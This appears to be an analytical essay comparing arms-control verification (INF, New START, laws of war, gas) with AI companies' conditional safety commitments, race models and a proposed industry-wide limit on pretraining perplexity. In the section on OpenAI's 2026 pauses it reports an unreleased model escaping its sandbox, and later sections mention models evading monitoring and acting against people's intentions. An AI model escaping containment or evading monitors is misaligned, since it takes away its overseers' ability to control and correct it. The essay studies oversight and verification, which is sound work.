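Suppose each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs. However, a single extra space in one file would make both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run each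 other instead of comparing texts. These are more robust because they respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same way.

These theories all assume that the players know for certain what they need to know about each other. In Bade and colleagues' model, each player knows which options the other has permanently given up. The lawyers recognise each other's type, and the program that a player reads is the one that will run. Governments seldom have such certainty, so they still need a good chance of detecting cheating.

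Players may also have secrets that affect how they would fare in a conflict. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that players can sometimes reach an efficient agreement by promising to reveal a secret only if the other side makes a suitable commitment, in cases where unconditional disclosure cannot produce one. This matters for arms control because an inspector looking for forbidden weapons may also discover other things.

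### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting arms is that inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating without showing where a country is weak. If it does show this, the inspecting side may do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep to the agreement.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that inspections which catch cheating with probability d also reveal enough for the inspecting side to get 1 + 2.5d by turning on its partner. It prefers the agreement, worth 3, as long as d is below 80 per cent. Deterring cheating takes a d of at least 50 per cent, so any level of inspection between 50 and 80 per cent will work. If inspections reveal twice as much, the inspecting side can get 1 + 5d, and the agreement is safe only when d is below 40 per cent. No level of inspection will then work, because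 anything below 40 per cent is too low to deter cheating.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the cheating and however slow the response. In their model, the other side would respond just as slowly without an agreement, so a cheat whom inspectors detect at once gains nothing compared with having no agreement. In the table above, a slow response can defeat even perfect inspection because keeping to the limit leaves the honest side further behind than it would otherwise be. A country that has closed its missile factories, for example, may respond more slowly than one that never stopped building. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

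Their historical cases fit the argument well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft, and Britain feared that inspectors would see what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on AI development would be similarly hard to check, since civilian and military users need much the same chips.

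Weapons inspections in Iraq threatened Saddam Hussein himself. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at his palaces and at sites connected with that office. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam was hiding weapons.

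These cases show that leaders worried about exposing their secrets, but it is harder to show that this worry alone prevented an agreement, because a government that means to cheat can make the same objection to inspectors as an honest one. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of this arming better inspections could have prevented.

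### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is one of the few arms agreements with intrusive inspections. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, with either nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

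These missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets.

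From 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union worked out a narrower inspection system. Each would let the other's inspectors monitor one missile factory, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its generals were hiding their own inefficiency more than protecting any real secrets. Both sides knew the system could miss some violations but thought it good enough.

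Under the treaty, inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone. Each side then had to rely on its own satellites and spies.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later named the 9M729, and by 2017 it said Russia had deployed it. American intelligence officials explained that Russia had first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

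Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 km. Its main countercharge was that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. It also objected to American armed drones and to the target missiles used in defence tests. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. It suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Later that month it fired a Tomahawk from a similar launcher on land, which did not prove Russia's charge but made it easier to believe.

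If the American account, which NATO allies endorsed, is right, Russia cheated and the United States detected it. But five years passed between the public American accusation and the American withdrawal, and the withdrawal freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. A country that wants to punish a violation without ending the treaty needs a smaller penalty, and the United States had not found one that worked.

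Weak inspection was a separate problem. Inspectors could no longer examine suspicious missiles, and Russia's display of the 9M729's launch tube in January 2019 could not establish the missile's range. But extending the old inspections might not have been enough, because the Russian factory that American inspectors had monitored made ballistic missiles, while a different company built the 9M729.

Better inspection in Russia could not have limited China's missiles, because China had never signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 missiles and that the treaty would have banned about 95 per cent of them. China refused to join. It would have had to give up most of its missile force, whereas the United States and Russia had given up a much smaller part of their arsenals.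 The United States could still counter China under the treaty by putting missiles on ships and aircraft, although ships and aircraft generally cost more than truck launchers.

Nobody can say whether the United States would have stayed in the treaty if only one of these problems had existed. Russia's violation gave the United States legal grounds to leave, but President Trump also mentioned China when he announced his intention in October 2018. In 2024 the United States sent the Philippines a launcher for missiles of the range the treaty had banned, so it evidently valued the freedom to deploy them in Asia. Russia said in August 2025 that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

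### Which laws of war states keep

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) looks for a general pattern, since a few famous treaties can't show how often mutual limits work. It treats the laws of war as an agreement that the two sides enforce themselves through reciprocity.

According to Chilton's review of Morrow's work, the data cover every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of warring states, Morrow judged how well each side had kept the rules in nine areas, such as the treatment of prisoners.

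The detailed figures come from a draft book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009). In 947 cases with evidence of what a side had done, compliance was full in 41 per cent, high in 32 per cent, low in 21 per cent and absent in 6 per cent. Compliance varied greatly between rules, which the table lists from best kept to worst.

| Area | Who can usually break the rule |
|---|---|
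| Chemical and biological weapons | Only commanders who issue the weapons |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots |
| Cultural property | Individual soldiers |
| Enemy wounded | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | Individual soldiers |
| Civilians | Individual soldiers |

Morrow thinks the second column explains the first. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner, even if his government has forbidden it. The enemy can't easily tell whether the killing was a policy or a crime, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to keep the rule. These are the false alarms that raised the detection threshold earlier. Nobody uses mustard gas by accident or on a private's initiative, so the enemy has little doubt about who is responsible. Government policy still did the most harm. Compliance was low or absent in nearly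 three fifths of the cases where violations followed from policy, but it remained high in about two thirds of the cases involving individuals.

The two sides usually had similar levels of compliance. The levels were the same in 54 per cent of comparisons and no more than one level apart in 93 per cent. The two sides may have been responding to each other's behaviour, or some wars may be brutal for reasons that affect both sides.

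To separate these explanations, Morrow used a statistical model to predict one side's compliance from the other's, controlling for the type of rule, the type of government, relative power and other factors. Because each side's conduct may cause the other's, he also ran a version that replaced the enemy's actual conduct with an estimate based on other variables, and the link between the two sides' compliance remained.

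Simple comparisons showed almost no difference between states that had ratified a treaty and those that had not. In the full model, however, ratification by both sides made each respond 28 to 162 per cent more strongly to the other's conduct, depending on the comparison. It also made full compliance slightly more likely. This improvement may have been small because reciprocity can spread violations as well as prevent them. A treaty that makes retaliation more likely helps only if the threat of retaliation deters the first violation. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that violations tend to come early in a war, so the threat often fails before either side has shown that it will retaliate.

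One-sided restraint was rare. Morrow searched for cases where one side mostly kept a rule while the other often committed major violations. In most of them, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate, such as a country with almost no bombers. He found only seven cases in which one side apparently chose to keep treating enemy wounded humanely while the enemy did not.

His evidence about some wars is thin, and where he had none for one side, he sometimes used a standard score. His results were similar when he left those cases out. He also cannot tell how often reciprocity succeeded, because two sides that both kept a rule may have feared retaliation or may never have wanted to break it.

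### Whether treaties protect civilians

In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied the deliberate killing of civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed no fewer civilians than states that had not. The same was true of democracies that had signed, and of wars in which both sides had signed.

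How many civilians governments killed depended on whether killing them looked useful. Governments killed more in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas and wars to seize territory. ISAF's restraint in Afghanistan partly fits this view, because its commanders had concluded that killing civilians would strengthen the Taliban.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues examined only the rule protecting civilians, which comes last in Morrow's ranking. This rule is hard to enforce because civilians usually can't retaliate against the soldiers who attack them, and a government may have no way to protect them except by attacking the enemy's civilians. Morrow combined this rule with others that are easier to enforce, so his average result does not show that treaties protect civilians. Treaties on gas or ceasefires could still be useful even though treaties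 have failed to protect civilians.

Both studies face the harder objection that states may sign only treaties whose terms they would have followed without signing. Jana von Stein (2005) argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that this explained most of the apparent effect of an International Monetary Fund agreement on currency restrictions. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) replied that an effect remained when they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories.

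The laws of war show some signs of the same sorting. Japan did not ratify the 1929 convention on prisoners of war and then treated its prisoners terribly. Democracies that ratified a treaty tended to keep it, while democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group in Morrow's draft. Aerial bombing, which no treaty has ever regulated, accounts for about a third of the gap between the two. For other governments, ratification was a weak predictor of behaviour.

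Sorting can't easily explain why joint ratification strengthens each side's response to the other. A state that was always going to treat prisoners well would do so whatever its enemy did. But the signatories in Morrow's data behaved better towards enemies who kept the rules and worse towards those who didn't, which suggests that the treaty affected what each expected from the other. Even a treaty that only sorts states can be useful, because a government whose enemy refuses to sign has some warning and can prepare.

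### Why armies in Europe did not use gas

The ban on chemical weapons, the best-kept rule in Morrow's ranking, had no inspectors for most of the twentieth century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but allowed states to make and store them. Several states, including Britain and France, ratified it on the condition that they could reply in kind.

Both sides entered the Second World War with stocks of gas and added to them. Winston Churchill warned in May 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. President Roosevelt made a similar threat in June 1943, although the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than the Allies' gases, but some of its experts believed the Allies had them too. Apart from a few reported local incidents, the armies in Europe did not use gas against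 each other.

The limit on gas did not need inspectors because it applied to use, not possession. An enemy would almost certainly detect a large gas attack at once and, if it had its own stocks, could retaliate within days. A ban on possession would have been much harder to check, and it would have removed the stocks that made the threat of retaliation believable.

States held back from using gas partly because they feared retaliation, but also for practical reasons. Gas slows an army that has to advance through it, and the German army still depended on horses, which are hard to protect. But states did use gas where they did not fear retaliation in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, as did Japan in China. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps.

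The threat of retaliation also has to exist before the first attack. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and claimed this was legal because the existing agreement banned only gas fired in projectiles. Britain and France had no gas ready but soon developed it, and France began firing gas shells in February 1916. In the 1980s Iraq used gas to stop larger Iranian forces, although both countries had joined the protocol. Iran retaliated only later and on a much smaller scale.

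### Nuclear limits after New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, with up to 18 inspections a year. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that in 2021 the Biden administration extended it for five years without conditions. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension, on the condition that Russia negotiate over weapons the treaty left out, such as short-range nuclear weapons and some new Russian designs.

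Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding much of its data.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing quickly, was never bound by it. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections. Satellites can still show how many missile silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, which American and Russian inspectors used to check in person.

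## AI companies that limit themselves while rivals may not

No treaty limits how fast companies may develop AI, so each company largely decides how much time to spend on safety. A company that delays a model's release for more testing may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c - s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

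A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 - e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, n teams in equilibrium all choose

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if µ is at least e × n.

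Suppose two teams each start at a safety level of 0.8, with µ and e both equal to 1. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by 1 percentage point, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore benefits overall from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent and each team expects 0.25, although both would have expected 0.5 if they had stayed completely safe.

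The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. A windfall clause, a promise by companies to share very large profits from AI, might reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea with the same race model.

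More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know how strong they are and how close their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead.

A later model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests the opposite. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use information only to adjust how much risk they take. Firms that keep choosing can slow down on condition that the other does too, but only if each can see how far the other has got.

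### When one team binds itself

The assumptions Armstrong and colleagues used can also give a team's best response to a rival that commits itself in advance, a case they did not examine. Suppose one team in the two-team example binds itself to complete safety and the other can see this. The other team's expected payoff from a safety level of s is s × (1 - s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82.

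The careful team now wins only one race in three, but its expected payoff is 0.33, compared with 0.25 when both teams cut corners. The risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent, because the rival can win most races with modest risks and has no reason to take large ones. However, the careful team must be bound to its safety level. Otherwise, once the rival has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the careful team could raise its payoff to about 0.43 by cutting its own level to 0.7.

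This result depends on the rival fearing a disaster too. If it thought there was no danger, it would cut its safety level to zero, win every race and cause a disaster every time.

Other models make different assumptions about who an accident hurts. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety develop AI faster, but only they bear the risk. If an accident in the two-team example ruined only the careless team and the careful one could still finish, the careful team would expect 0.46 instead of 0.33. Neither model includes the public's losses. A company that would bear only a small part of an accident's harm has less reason to be careful than society would want.

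The models also assume that teams make calm, calculated decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development and found that they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. A company that paused for safety and fell behind might neglect safety to catch up.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

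In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. The clause says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

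GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

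The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet.

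An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in particular situations. The two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads and no rival will soon catch up | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
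| Every rival at or near this level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind with weak protections | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" |

A reckless rival could have exploited the 2023 promise by waiting for Anthropic to stop and then overtaking it. The new promise prevents this, but it also gives less assurance to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether others are careful. It admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

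Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for the others to be careful first. If each promised only to match careful rivals, they could all be careful, or all be careless without breaking a promise. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads helps, but only while its lead is clear.

A clause like OpenAI's can be triggered by mistake. Suppose two careful companies have such clauses, and each has a one in ten chance every year of wrongly deciding that the other has dropped its safeguards. The chance that neither makes this mistake in five years is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment reduces this danger, because a rival could then correct OpenAI's error before reacting.

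Both companies can rewrite their policies. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, most with minor changes. A promise that a company can withdraw so easily is barely a commitment in Schelling's sense, whether or not it has conditions. The main deterrent to withdrawing it is public embarrassment, which did not stop Anthropic in February.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

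OpenAI has also stopped work without waiting for its rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI moved resources to safety work.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI then acted alone, pausing training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

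*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company gave no figure, and it was using the point to argue for rules that would also bind its rivals. Some of the loss may have been small, because earlier that month OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and chips the pause freed from training could have served customers. By November it also had an unreleased model stronger than those it sold.

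These pauses were short, and a company can make up eleven days much more easily than six months, so they are weak evidence of how far a longer pause would set it back. There is also no clear sign that rivals sped up to take advantage. That month Anthropic's chief executive instead called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for common measurements and shared incident reporting.

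### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a quantity that AI companies could jointly limit. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

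Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also published OpenAI's own figures. He conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

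Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

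Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives the scores of several older OpenAI models on the company's index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's.

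| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty with his proposal, so the two sides agree that the gap exists and disagree more about how much it matters.

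Kaplan also argued that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

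A company that faces a limit on pretraining could recover some of the lost capability by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. As an invented example, suppose it has 100 units of effort, and each unit adds 1 point of capability in pretraining or 0.8 in reinforcement learning. Without a limit, it puts everything into pretraining and reaches 100 points. If a limit stops pretraining at 50 units, it moves the other 50 to reinforcement learning and reaches 90 points, so halving the measured quantity, pretraining effort, reduces capability by only a tenth.

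### An outside view of the proposal

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a simple version in which companies stop lowering perplexity for at least a few months. In their extreme example of cheating, a very capable model could avoid the letter Z entirely. Its perplexity would then be infinite, because it would give zero probability to every text containing a Z.

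An auditor would easily spot that trick. It would be harder to judge a company that changed how its model divides text into pieces, or trained it to predict several pieces at once. Either change might have a good technical reason and still make the company's figures impossible to compare with a rival's. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain models to bring out abilities that a company had hidden.

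Larsen and colleagues worry more about the better training methods that companies would keep discovering while the limit holds but are not allowed to use. A company could apply them all at once if it broke the agreement or the limit ended. Thieves could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. As unused methods accumulate, cheating becomes more rewarding, so inspectors must catch a larger share of violations, as in the arms control example. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well, although a new idea is much harder to detect than a large training run.

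They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and that these could then find ways to build smarter AI under the same perplexity limit.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues would like companies to adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. It would slow at least one source of progress, and companies could add other measures later. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the proposal is incomplete, but it is less convincing against Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning, because a limit that shifts effort to a more dangerous kind of training could do harm before anyone extends it.

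Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger, but not all are easier to measure. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for the automation of AI research. The company revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two companies that distrust each other would find it even harder to agree on whether one of them had crossed it.

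### What an inspector could check

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. They take a long time to build, show up in satellite photographs and need as much electricity as a town. Their power use shows roughly how many chips they contain, but not what the chips are doing, and companies use much the same chips to train models as to answer customers' questions.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 29,000 chips about 100 days and draw 40 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site with about 700,000 chips could finish the same run in roughly four days and then go back to serving customers, and an inspector who saw only the electricity meter might not notice.

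Enforcing a limit on the computing power used in each training run would therefore require access to a company's records. The limit would also have to be lower than many people expect. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 operations, and often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that these included models that advanced the frontier. As training methods improve, companies can build stronger models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually lose its effect. For this reason, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, told Pachocki's readers in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz that perplexity was a much better measure than computing power alone.

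Perplexity is fairly easy to measure if the company cooperates. Larsen and colleagues think a third-party auditor could test every company's models on the same set of texts, which would remove much of the difficulty of comparing them. The auditor would still need to know that the company had handed over its strongest model. Companies keep some models for internal use, and a model file is far easier to hide than a missile.

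Checking whether an AI company keeps to its limits requires people inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, monitor these figures and report incidents.

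Such evaluators could see whether a company had started a forbidden training run or deliberately spoiled a perplexity score. They would also see trade secrets, which raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman described for arms inspections. An auditor who told rivals only whether the company was within the limit would reveal much less than published loss curves do. But the evaluators come at the company's invitation, so a company that meant to cheat could restrict what they saw or send them away. Rivals could treat that as a warning, though they wouldn't know what the company was hiding.

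An agreement between governments would be harder to check, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' training code. Researchers have proposed devices, built into AI chips or attached to them, that would record what kind of work the chips were doing without revealing the model. The government being inspected would control the building where the chips are kept and could try to tamper with the devices for months, so another government could rely on them only if they could withstand that.
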